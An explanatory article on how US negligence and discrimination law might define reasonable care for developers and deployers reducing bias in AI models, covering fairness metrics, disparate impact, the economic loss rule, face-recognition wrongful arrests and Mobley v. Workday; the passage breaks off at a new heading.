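# What Counts as Reasonable Care in Reducing Bias in Deployed AI Models

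## What do negligence and bias mean in law?

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. In the United States, judges have developed it case by case, and the details vary by state. Bias here means a systematic difference in a model's errors or outcomes between groups of people, such as a résumé screener turning away more women than men or a diagnostic tool missing more disease in Black patients than in white ones. This definition does not settle whether a given bias is unlawful. The legal question is how much a company must do to find and reduce such differences when it deploys a model.

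The idea of reasonable care applies to bias in AI models through three areas of law. The first is common-law negligence, where an injured person sues and a court decides whether the defendant was careful enough. The second is legislation that borrows the wording. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) quotes a California bill on a developer's "duty to take reasonable care" to avoid models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That bill was not about bias and never became law, but lawmakers have used similar language elsewhere. The third is discrimination law, which rarely uses the phrase. Even so, an employer defending a hiring test has to answer much the same questions, such as whether the test serves a real purpose and whether a less harmful one was available. Courts have applied discrimination law to hiring tests for more than fifty years, but they have far less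 precedent on negligence and AI. Fathom, a group that works on AI governance, calls the tort precedent "relatively thin", and there is no settled line of negligence decisions on biased models.

### The four elements of negligence

A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damages, each to the standard of "more likely than not". LibreTexts' *Negligence*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives an example. David is driving when his passenger insists that he watch a video on her phone. He glances down, the car veers, and he hits Sarah, who is lawfully crossing the street. David owed it to the people around him to drive carefully (duty). He took his eyes off the road (breach). If he had kept watching the road, the car would not have hit Sarah (causation), and a court can award her money for her serious injuries (damages).

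In the example, Kevin, who has neglected his faulty brakes for years, then crashes into the ambulance carrying Sarah, and she dies. She would not have been in the ambulance but for David's glance, so he is a factual cause of her death. Many lawyers separate factual cause from the question of whether he should pay for her death, which they call proximate cause or scope of liability. The test in the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, compares the harm that occurred with the kind of harm that made the conduct careless (Steenson, 2023).

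In a negligence claim, whether the defendant owed a duty of care is mostly a question of law for the judge, and in most cases nobody contests it, according to Newly Possible's *Torts notes*. The judge also decides which standard of care applies. The jury then decides whether the defendant met that standard, unless the evidence leaves nothing to dispute, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*. The jury normally decides causation and damages too.

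Foreseeability means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm. Some courts treat it as part of duty, but the Third Restatement moves it to breach, and so to the jury. Iowa's Supreme Court took the Restatement's approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), and *The Impact of Delegating Foreseeability Analysis to the Finder of Fact* (2015) examines that change. When foreseeability is part of duty, a company accused of releasing a biased model can ask a judge to end the case early on the ground that nobody could have expected the harm, an argument that will more often have to wait for a jury when foreseeability is part of breach.

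### Breach depends on conduct

The usual measure of breach is what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the same circumstances. This person is not the average person. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that the average person may sometimes text while driving, while the reasonable person would not. In the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the court rejected the defence that a man had sincerely used his own best judgment. He had built a haystack on the edge of his land, and when his neighbour warned him repeatedly that it could catch fire, he said he would chance it. The stack burned and the fire spread to the neighbour's cottages.

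Choi applies the same objective test to people who build AI. An unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows, and ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse. But they would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that has not yet become standard practice.

A bad result therefore does not prove a breach. Fathom gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not in itself negligent, though speeding at night along a winding residential road may well be. Carelessness that injures no one is not negligence in law either. Choi notes that a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not been negligent in the legal sense. Likewise, a company that never tested its model for bias would owe nothing in negligence if the model harmed no one. If a disparity is discovered after release, the jury would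 still have to decide what the company knew or should have known beforehand, which tests and fixes were available, and whether their cost was out of proportion to the harm they would have prevented (the comparison that lawyers call the Hand formula).

Earlier conduct is hard to judge. Fathom worries about the juror who must decide, perhaps ten years later, whether an AI company chose sensible evaluations while the field was unsettled. By then, both the model's flaw and the remedy will look obvious.

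The damages element is another obstacle for some bias claims, because courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss. The typical injury in negligence is to a body or to property, as when a missed diagnosis harms a patient. A rejected job applicant loses a salary, which helps explain why disputes over hiring tools have mostly gone through discrimination law.

### Measuring bias

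A model can be biased by one measure and unbiased by another. In the invented figures below, two résumé screeners each assess 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. "Qualified" means the applicant would in fact do the job well.

| | Screener 1, group A | Screener 1, group B | Screener 2, group A | Screener 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Applicants selected | 40 | 40 | 52 | 31 |
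| Qualified but rejected | 14 of 50 (28%) | 26 of 50 (52%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Unqualified but selected | 4 of 50 (8%) | 16 of 50 (32%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |

Screener 1 selects 40% of each group, but it is much less accurate for group B. It rejects more than half of that group's qualified applicants and lets through four times as many unqualified ones. Screener 2 makes mistakes at the same rate for both groups but selects far fewer people from group B, because fewer of that group's applicants in this pool are qualified. "Qualified" may not have been measured fairly either, since the label often comes from an employer's past decisions, which may have been prejudiced.

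In *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, Páez (2021) describes a study in which two measures of fairness gave different results for real products. Le Chen and colleagues searched for 35 job titles in 20 American cities on the résumé search engines of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, collecting data on more than 855,000 candidates. They checked group fairness by comparing the spread of men's and women's ranks, and individual fairness by checking whether candidates with similar features appeared at similar ranks. The engines were significantly unfair by the group measure, but the gender gap was small by the individual measure. Páez also cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan that, outside rare special cases, no system can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. A company told simply to "remove the bias" must therefore choose which measure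 of fairness to use, and a court judging its care will need to know which one it chose and why.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employers can be liable for two kinds of discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The first, disparate treatment, is intentional discrimination, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. An employer who sorts applicants by race commits disparate treatment whatever the motive. In other cases the plaintiff has to show intent, which is difficult when the employer used a model. Páez observes that most bias in trained models is unintentional, and that an employer who did want to discriminate could use a variable that stands in for race or sex and deny knowing that it did.

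Disparate impact covers neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, and it requires no proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the employer, holding that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also prohibited practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

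Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a case that reaches trial now has three steps:

1. **Disparity.** The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. An imbalance in the workforce as a whole is not enough.
2. **Business necessity.** The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
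3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refused to adopt another practice that would serve the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

Plaintiffs seldom succeed in these cases. Páez reports average success rates of 25.1% in federal district courts and 19.2% on appeal, from samples of decisions between 1983 and 2002.

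Since 1978, federal agencies have offered the four-fifths rule as a screening guideline for the first step. The rule flags any group whose selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. In the table, Screener 2 selects 31% of group B and 52% of group A, a ratio of about 60%, so the rule flags it. Screener 1 has a ratio of 100% and passes, although its errors fall far more heavily on group B. Some vendors adjust their models to meet the rule so that their clients never have to argue business necessity. Páez warns that this does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups.

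The federal government has now turned against much of this framework. In June 2026 the Justice Department published an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which argues that unequal effects should lead to liability only where they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On this reading, an employer's justification need only be rational, and ordinary selection tests count as job-related from the outset. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It also plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

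None of this repeals the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells the firm's clients that the opinion lacks the force of law. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that they should be able to bring these claims against AI screeners in particular. Burrows thinks the old test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, still works when a machine scores the résumé.

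### Negligence between intent and effects

In tort terms, disparate treatment resembles an intentional wrong. Páez compares disparate impact to strict liability, under which a defendant is liable for harm regardless of fault. In 1993, the law professor David Oppenheimer proposed negligence as a standard between the two. Under his theory, an employer is liable for discrimination that it knew or should have known about and could have prevented. An employer fails to act reasonably if it passes over a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the business equally well.

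Disparate-impact liability is only loosely comparable to strict liability, because an employer can defend a disparate impact by showing business necessity, and a truly strict rule would allow no such defense. Oppenheimer's test for carelessness is very close to the last step of a disparate-impact case, so negligence and disparate-impact law overlap. Still, his theory is a scholar's proposal, and courts still apply *Griggs* and the 1991 statute.

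Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool shows what the middle position would add. Amazon trained it on ten years of its own employees' résumés, most of them from men, and the tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" or the names of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected this, could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways, and scrapped the project. Suppose another employer had used the same tool without checking it. A plaintiff would struggle to prove intent. Under an effects test, a court would consider how many women the tool rejected, and then the employer's justification. Under a negligence test, the court would focus on the employer's failure to check the tool. By that standard, Amazon acted reasonably well and the other employer acted badly, though the model is identical.

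### Developers, deployers and types of model

A biased decision usually involves two companies, a developer and a deployer. The developer builds the model, or substantially modifies it or a tool based on it. The deployer, such as an employer, lender or hospital, uses the tool to make decisions about people. Choi likewise separates negligence in designing, testing and maintaining a system from negligence in using one that somebody else trained. A company can be both developer and deployer, as Amazon was.

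Developers and deployers can prevent harm in different ways. A developer controls the training data and can compare versions of a model before release. A deployer sees the actual applicants or patients and decides how much weight to give a score. An employer that rents a screening tool generally cannot alter it, and Páez notes that vendors rarely disclose how they built or validated their products. Title VII mainly targets employers, and Páez leaves open whether vendors can or should be liable under it. Negligence law does not focus on employers in this way, which is one reason it appeals to people who want to hold developers liable.

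Choi expects reasonable care to vary with the type of system and the field of use. A résumé screener has one task and a countable output, so its developer can calculate selection and error rates for each group before anyone relies on it. A general-purpose language model produces text for millions of uses, many unknown to its developer, and has no selection rate until someone asks it to rank candidates. Its developer can test for stereotyped answers, or for rankings that change with the name on a résumé, but cannot test every setting in which a deployer might use it. A deployer that substantially modifies a general model to make a hiring tool also becomes a developer and takes on a developer's testing responsibilities.

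## Do AI developers owe a legal duty to the people their models disadvantage?

Under the Third Restatement of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people at risk, including strangers. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. A developer whose diagnostic tool misses cancers in Black patients is in much the same position, so its lawyers would probably concentrate on breach and causation.

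Most people harmed by a biased model suffer no physical injury. They lose a job or a loan, or suffer emotional distress, and courts have long restricted negligence claims for such losses. If the judge finds that the developer owed the plaintiff no duty, the claim fails, however careless the developer was.

### Lost money and distress

The economic loss rule restricts claims for purely financial losses. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the charterers who had hired the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The Supreme Court refused them compensation because the damaged property belonged to the ship's owners. In *The Economic Loss Rule*, Farnsworth calls the rule's growth the most important development in American tort law in a generation, and also the most confusing, because courts draw the rule's boundaries differently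 from state to state.

Courts usually defend the rule by arguing that financial losses can spread from one careless act with no obvious stopping point, and that people who do business together can divide such risks by contract. California's Supreme Court applied it in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas leak near Los Angeles had driven thousands of households from their homes for months, and local businesses sued over lost trade. The court held that the gas company had no duty to protect the businesses from purely financial harm.

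This reasoning only partly fits a rejected job applicant. The number of victims could be enormous, since one flawed screener may serve thousands of employers. But the model scores each applicant individually, so the losses do not spread from one victim to others as they did after the gas leak. An applicant also cannot negotiate with a vendor whose name she may never see. California courts sometimes allow recovery after weighing several factors, including whether the defendant's work was meant to affect the plaintiff and how certain her loss is. The first of these would help the applicant, because a screener is meant to sort applicants. The second would be harder to meet, because few of 300 applicants for one job could show that they would have got it.

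The established exceptions help the rejected applicant less. The American Law Institute (2018) approved a separate Restatement on economic harm, which covers professional negligence, negligent misrepresentation and negligent performance of services. These claims generally belong to a client, or to someone who relied on the defendant's information or work. If a vendor's misleading score leads an employer to hire the wrong person, the employer might have a claim because it relied on the score, but the better candidate it rejected did not rely on it and has no claim.

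Courts are also wary of negligence claims for distress alone. Someone who breaks a leg through another's negligence can recover damages for the resulting distress. Without a physical injury, many states require the plaintiff to have been in immediate physical danger, or limit recovery to a few situations in which severe distress is especially likely, such as the mishandling of a relative's body. An insulting answer from a chatbot is unlikely to qualify.

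The table sorts common harms from a biased model by type of loss. The third column gives the general position in American law, which courts have hardly begun to apply to biased models.

| Harm | Main loss | Duty in negligence? | Other claims available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnosis | Physical injury | Usually | Product liability |
| Arrest after a false face match | Liberty | Disputed | False arrest, malicious prosecution, constitutional claims |
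| Lost job | Pay | Usually not | Employment discrimination statutes |
| Lost loan | Credit, or a fair price for it | Usually not | Credit and housing discrimination statutes |
| Insulting output | Dignity, distress | Rarely | Defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress |

A California decision shows how difficult a claim over a lost loan would be. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), a homeowner who had lost his house in a foreclosure sale argued that the bank had carelessly handled his request to modify his loans. The state's Supreme Court held that the bank owed him no duty in tort to process the request with care. The court relied heavily on the loan contract between the bank and the homeowner, which a first-time applicant would not have, so *Sheen* does not settle a claim over a biased refusal. But if a bank owes no such duty to its own borrower, an applicant will struggle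 to show that the developer of the bank's credit model, with whom she has no relationship, owes her one.

### Arrests after a false face match

A wrongful arrest is harder to classify because loss of liberty is neither a bodily injury nor a purely financial loss. The law has protected liberty for centuries through claims such as false arrest and malicious prosecution, and some courts allow only those claims after a wrongful arrest. In *Boose v. City of Rochester* (1979), a New York appeals court held that a person wrongly arrested by the police could not sue them under general principles of negligence.

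Canada's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Hill v. Hamilton-Wentworth Regional Police Services Board* (2007). Jason Hill, an Indigenous man, spent more than 20 months in jail for a robbery he did not commit. During the investigation, police had shown witnesses a photo line-up of Hill and eleven white men. The court held that police owe suspects a duty to investigate with reasonable care, but Hill lost because the majority judged the officers by the standards of 1995, when line-up practices varied widely, and found no breach. American courts need not follow *Hill*, but it is a rare negligence decision about an identification procedure with an obvious racial imbalance.

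American plaintiffs have mostly sued the police and the businesses that use face recognition. Jason Killinger was leaving a casino in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 when its face-recognition system matched him to a man whom the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in his own name, but a police officer arrested him. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the casino has settled with Killinger, and a judge has allowed him to add the city to his suit for failing to train its officers. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), a failure-to-train claim requires deliberate indifference to people's rights, which is a higher bar than negligence. Nobody has publicly identified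 the company that supplied the software.

Killinger is white, but most of the people in the known cases are Black. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, while Biometric Update calls Killinger's at least the twelfth. In one of the worst cases, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a system matched him to a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face and police arrested him for a brutal assault.

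If Gatlin or Killinger sued the developer for negligence, the developer would blame the police, who made the arrests without corroboration. The plaintiff could answer that officers predictably trust such systems too much, and that the developer could have made this less likely by rejecting poor images or reporting the system's uncertainty honestly. The Reno software reportedly rated its match as 100% certain, although a face match is always a matter of probability. The plaintiff would not need to prove racial bias, but evidence that the system made more errors on Black faces would strengthen the claim by showing who was most at risk and how often errors occurred.

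Federal regulators acted against the deployer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, by banning it from using face recognition in its stores for five years. False matches had led staff to confront innocent customers and search an 11-year-old girl, and the false-positive rate was higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Poor training and poor photographs contributed, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

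### When a statute displaces negligence

A discrimination statute may displace a negligence claim even where negligence law would recognise a duty. Title VII does not displace most state-law claims, so whether the negligence claim survives usually depends on how a state's courts read that state's own discrimination act.

Texas has taken a restrictive view. In *Waffle House v. Williams* (2010), a waitress complained that a cook had sexually harassed her, and a jury found the restaurant chain liable for negligently supervising and retaining him. The Texas Supreme Court overturned the award because the negligence was entangled with harassment that the state's employment discrimination act already covered, and the act had its own complaint procedure and limits on damages. Illinois courts ask whether the plaintiff can prove her claim without relying on a duty that the state's Human Rights Act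 created. In *Maksimovic v. Tsogalis* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court applied this test and let an employee sue for assault, battery and false imprisonment, even though the same facts amounted to sexual harassment.

Other courts let both kinds of claim proceed. California's Supreme Court held in *Rojo v. Kliger* (1990) that the state's discrimination act adds to common-law claims and does not replace them. A federal judge in Pennsylvania reached a similar result in *Klingaman v. J&R Schugel Trucking*, where a former employee alleged that the company knew of his supervisor's tendency to harass and did nothing. According to Barley Snyder's *An Employee's Violent or Harassing Propensities May Expose Employers to Negligent Supervision* (2025), the judge acknowledged conflicting decisions but found nothing in the state's discrimination act that barred a negligence claim. But the negligence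 claim had to rest on traditional negligence principles and could not simply restate the discrimination claim.

That condition would be a problem for a rejected applicant. She would be alleging that a vendor carelessly built a tool that turned away women or Black people, which is hard to describe without restating a discrimination claim. Her claim would probably fail in Texas for that reason, and it might also fail in the court that decided *Klingaman*. A patient whose cancer went untreated, or a man jailed for a stranger's crime, has an injury that discrimination statutes were not written to remedy. Displacement is therefore most likely to defeat the claims that the economic loss rule already threatens.

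Courts displace negligence claims because the legislature has provided another remedy. An applicant who sues a vendor that the discrimination statute doesn't cover has no other remedy against it, so the case for displacing her negligence claim is much weaker.

Some statutes remove the doubt by expressly covering negligence. The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars most negligence suits against credit bureaus and similar companies over the information they report, unless they acted with malice or intent to injure. In exchange, it lets consumers sue under the Act when such a company negligently violates it.

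### Discrimination law as a duty of care

Several scholars argue that discrimination law already contains something like a duty of care, or should. *Negligent Discrimination* (Oppenheimer, 1993) proposes holding employers liable for failing to prevent discrimination that they knew of or should have expected. The idea suits models well because developers can test for disparities before release and can often train many similarly accurate models that differ in how they treat each group. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, from the technology and civil rights group Upturn, argues on this basis that an employer or lender cannot call a model "necessary" if reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate one with less disparate effect. Although this argument interprets disparate-impact law, its test of reasonable effort amounts to a standard of care.

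In *Rethinking Rights After the Second Reconstruction* (2014), Stanford law professor Richard Thompson Ford makes the broader claim that Title VII imposes a duty on employers to avoid decisions that needlessly perpetuate inequality. In his view, when judges argue about "intent" and "causation", they are really arguing about how much an employer must do. He concedes that courts and litigants do not describe their disputes this way, and that most probably do not think of them this way.

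Ford's best evidence is *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (1998), in which the Supreme Court used the language of negligence. When a supervisor's harassment has not led to a tangible employment action such as a dismissal, the employer can defend itself by proving that it "exercised reasonable care to prevent and correct promptly" the harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. An employee who was harassed can therefore lose, which Ford thinks makes sense only if the law's purpose is to make employers careful. But the defence does not cover tangible actions such as a refusal to hire, so an employer could not use it to excuse a biased screener.

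Ford's other main example, *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), is weaker support for his account of existing law, though it helps his case for reform. The plaintiffs said that the company gave local managers almost complete discretion over pay and promotion, which left women exposed to prejudice. Ford describes this as negligence because Wal-Mart kept a risky system and did little to reduce the risk. The Supreme Court refused to let the women sue as a class because they had not identified a common discriminatory policy. If Title VII imposed a general duty of care, the failure to take precautions could have counted as that policy.

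Ford thinks employers should answer for discrimination that they can prevent as institutions, without policing everything their staff say. A hiring model would be easier to bring within such a duty than the prejudices of thousands of managers, because it is part of the formal hiring process and the company can test it, change it or switch it off.

More recently, *The Invisible Ban* (2021) proposed a separate claim for negligent disparate impact to fill the same gap between intentional wrongs and strict liability. It argues that the wording of Title VII already suggests the elements of duty, causation and injury. The claim would keep adapted versions of the business-necessity defence and the search for less discriminatory alternatives, and would let victims recover compensatory damages, which they cannot get in a disparate-impact case today. *Intent and Liability in Employment Discrimination*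 describes an emerging consensus among scholars that the concept of discriminatory intent should expand to include negligent discrimination, as well as implicit and structural bias.

The main obstacle to all these proposals is Congress's 1991 revision of Title VII, which allowed compensatory damages for intentional discrimination but expressly excluded practices that are unlawful only because of their disparate impact. A court that awarded such damages for negligent disparate impact would undo that choice. The last step of a disparate-impact case is also narrower than a negligence standard, because at that step the plaintiff wins only if the employer "refuses" to adopt the less discriminatory practice. An employer that never looked for one can argue that it did not refuse, whereas in negligence the failure to look could be the breach.

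A duty of care could also leave some victims worse off. Ford would free an employer that met its duty from liability for otherwise lawful decisions, and he openly sets aside the idea that every victim of discrimination deserves a day in court. Under his approach, an applicant might lose a disparate-impact case that she could win under current law against an employer that was careful but cannot justify its test.

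### Mobley v. Workday

These theories mostly concern employers. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading attempt to hold the developer of a hiring tool liable. It is a discrimination case, and no judge in it has decided whether Workday owed applicants a duty of care in negligence.

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using it and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court dismissed his original complaint against Workday because it did not adequately explain how federal discrimination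 law covered the company.

Mobley's amended complaint was more successful. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that a third party is such an agent when an employer hands over a traditional function such as hiring. Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had handed over the task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Judge Lin saw no reason to treat the delegation differently because software did the work instead of a person.

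She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in the decision. At the hearing, she had also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does so. Without agent liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC supported Mobley at this stage. The federal government later turned against disparate-impact enforcement.

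The same order shows that discrimination law leaves out the question of carelessness. Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has discriminatory effects does not amount to intent. In negligence, by contrast, a vendor that knew its tool was turning away older applicants and did nothing would be an obvious candidate for breach. Mobley's surviving claims were for disparate impact, which he can win without proving that Workday was careless.

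The agent theory is harder to apply to general-purpose models. If an employer pastes résumés into a chatbot and asks it to rank them, the chatbot does more than a spreadsheet, but its developer may not know that the employer is using it to hire. Judge Lin's test depends on the function that the employer delegated, which favours liability, but she was considering a company whose business is selling hiring software. If courts do treat vendors as agents, applicants will gain a statutory remedy against them, which would make a separate negligence claim easier to displace in a state like Texas.

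The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley notify other applicants aged forty and over and invite them to join the age claim. The standard at this stage is low, close to whether the allegations are plausible, and the order only permitted the notices. Workday had suggested that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people, but Judge Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to deny notice. In a negligence case, Workday could use the same figure to argue that it owed no duty, since fear of unlimited liability is one of the main reasons for the economic loss rule.

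In March 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims only by existing employees, not applicants. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had accepted that argument in earlier cases (HR Dive, 2026). In June she ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data as privileged. In July she refused to let Workday take the question about applicants straight to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*).

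The March ruling dismissed the claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because the plaintiffs had not connected them to the state, but it let the plaintiffs try again. They then alleged that Workday designs, trains and operates its tools at its California headquarters, and on June 22 Judge Lin allowed the claims to proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that she also rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend on its customers' liability. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in activities the Act regulates. Judge Lin's June decision comes closer than any other ruling in the case to giving developers a duty of their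 own, although the duty comes from a statute.

Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring and that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. On November 10, 2026, it asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. Workday also argues that each employer chose whether to switch the features on, and that applicants report the same rejections and unanswered applications from the 112 employers that did as from the nearly 500 that did not. If the data bear this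 out, the plaintiffs will have trouble showing that the software caused their losses, which they would also have to prove in a negligence claim.

Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Bussing guesses in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that Workday is trying to narrow the dispute so it can settle before the case makes law that would hurt its business. If it settles, no appeals court will have ruled on whether a vendor like Workday is an employer's agent.

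## When is a biased outcome foreseeable?

Harm can be foreseeable even if the way it came about was not, as long as the kind of harm was. In the Scottish case of *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that the explosion did not need to be foreseeable, because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

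Deciding whether two harms are of the same kind can be hard. In *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker at an English factory knocked a lid into a vat of molten liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody knew about at the time made the liquid erupt over a man standing nearby. The man lost his case because the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, although a splash would have burned him too. American courts follow much the same rule and face the same difficulty, but they have no settled way of applying the rule to biased models.

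Suppose a résumé screener rejects a 58-year-old accountant because it has learned to mark down people who graduated before 1995. If a court describes the harm as "some group bias", any developer today should have foreseen it, but that description covers almost every complaint about a model and doesn't help the developer decide what to test. Describing the harm as "this applicant's rejection" is too narrow. The developer had never heard of the accountant, and courts do not require a developer to know who will be harmed, just as they do not require a speeding driver to know which pedestrian he will hit.

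"Bias against older applicants" is the most useful description because it points to the precaution of comparing older and younger applicants' scores. The developer need not have guessed that graduation dates would be the cause. There is also good evidence that this kind of bias was foreseeable. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites a meta-analysis of nearly all the experiments published between 2005 and 2020 in which researchers sent employers matched fictitious applications. It found that employers discriminated against older candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. A model trained on employers' past decisions may well learn to do the same.

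### Opaque models

Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that AI weakens negligence law because people who rely on a model often cannot tell when it is wrong. He is writing about users such as doctors, not developers. Anyone can see that a self-driving car made an error when it hits something, but a doctor may have no way to check a particular result from a diagnostic tool that finds patterns no human can see. If no amount of care would have revealed the error, the doctor was not careless. Courts would have to hold doctors liable for every such error or for none, and Selbst doubts that they would hold doctors liable for all of them.

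He concedes that the general kind of harm remains foreseeable. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and one of its moves was so strange that an expert took it for a mistake. Nobody could have predicted that move, but it was still a move within the game of Go. Similarly, when a diagnostic tool fails, the result is a misdiagnosis, as anyone would expect.

Selbst imagines a tool that is much better than doctors at detecting a condition in men but only slightly better in women. The doctor doesn't know about the difference, because the manufacturer tested only overall accuracy or documented the tool badly. A woman dies after a misdiagnosis. If the doctor had missed the condition unaided, this could have been a simple malpractice case. But the doctor relied on a tool that was safer than her own judgment, so the family cannot recover damages from her. This reasoning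 is persuasive about the doctor's liability, but the manufacturer could have found the gap by separating its test results by sex.

A developer can run that test on an opaque model. Kim and Eisler (2026) point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that a tester can give a model a set of applicants, separate the results by race and measure the difference without knowing how the model works. A hiring manager's reasoning is also hidden, and nobody can make the manager repeat a decision with only one detail changed. Kim and Eisler are defending disparate-impact law, but their point also answers Selbst's argument when the defendant is a developer. Selbst's argument still holds for individual errors, since a developer may know that its tool misses more cancers in women without knowing which women's cancers it will miss.

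Páez replies to Selbst that discrimination by hiring models is "foreseeable by default". He argues that by 2021 researchers and journalists had exposed too many biased tools for an employer to claim surprise. He cites Amazon's recruiting tool and 21 experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, in which 17,370 simulated users collected more than 600,000 Google ads. In several of the experiments, Google showed ads for the best-paid jobs to men more often than to women. Páez concludes that precautions against bias are part of an employer's duty of care, and he would make the employer prove that it took them.

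Páez's examples are enough to show that a careful employer would have checked its hiring model for bias. A plaintiff does not need to prove that bias was more likely than not. Hospitals screen donated blood for viruses that very few donors carry, because the harm is serious and the test is available. The examples do not establish that most hiring models are biased. Páez calls them a small sample and a "hodgepodge" of different systems, and a biased tool attracts more publicity than an unbiased one.

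He also confuses foreseeability with breach when he claims that the harm becomes unforeseeable once an employer has taken precautions. An employer that tests its model and finds a disparity can foresee the harm better than before. If it then does what it reasonably can to reduce the disparity, it avoids liability because it was careful, even though it expected some bias to remain.

### Inadequate data

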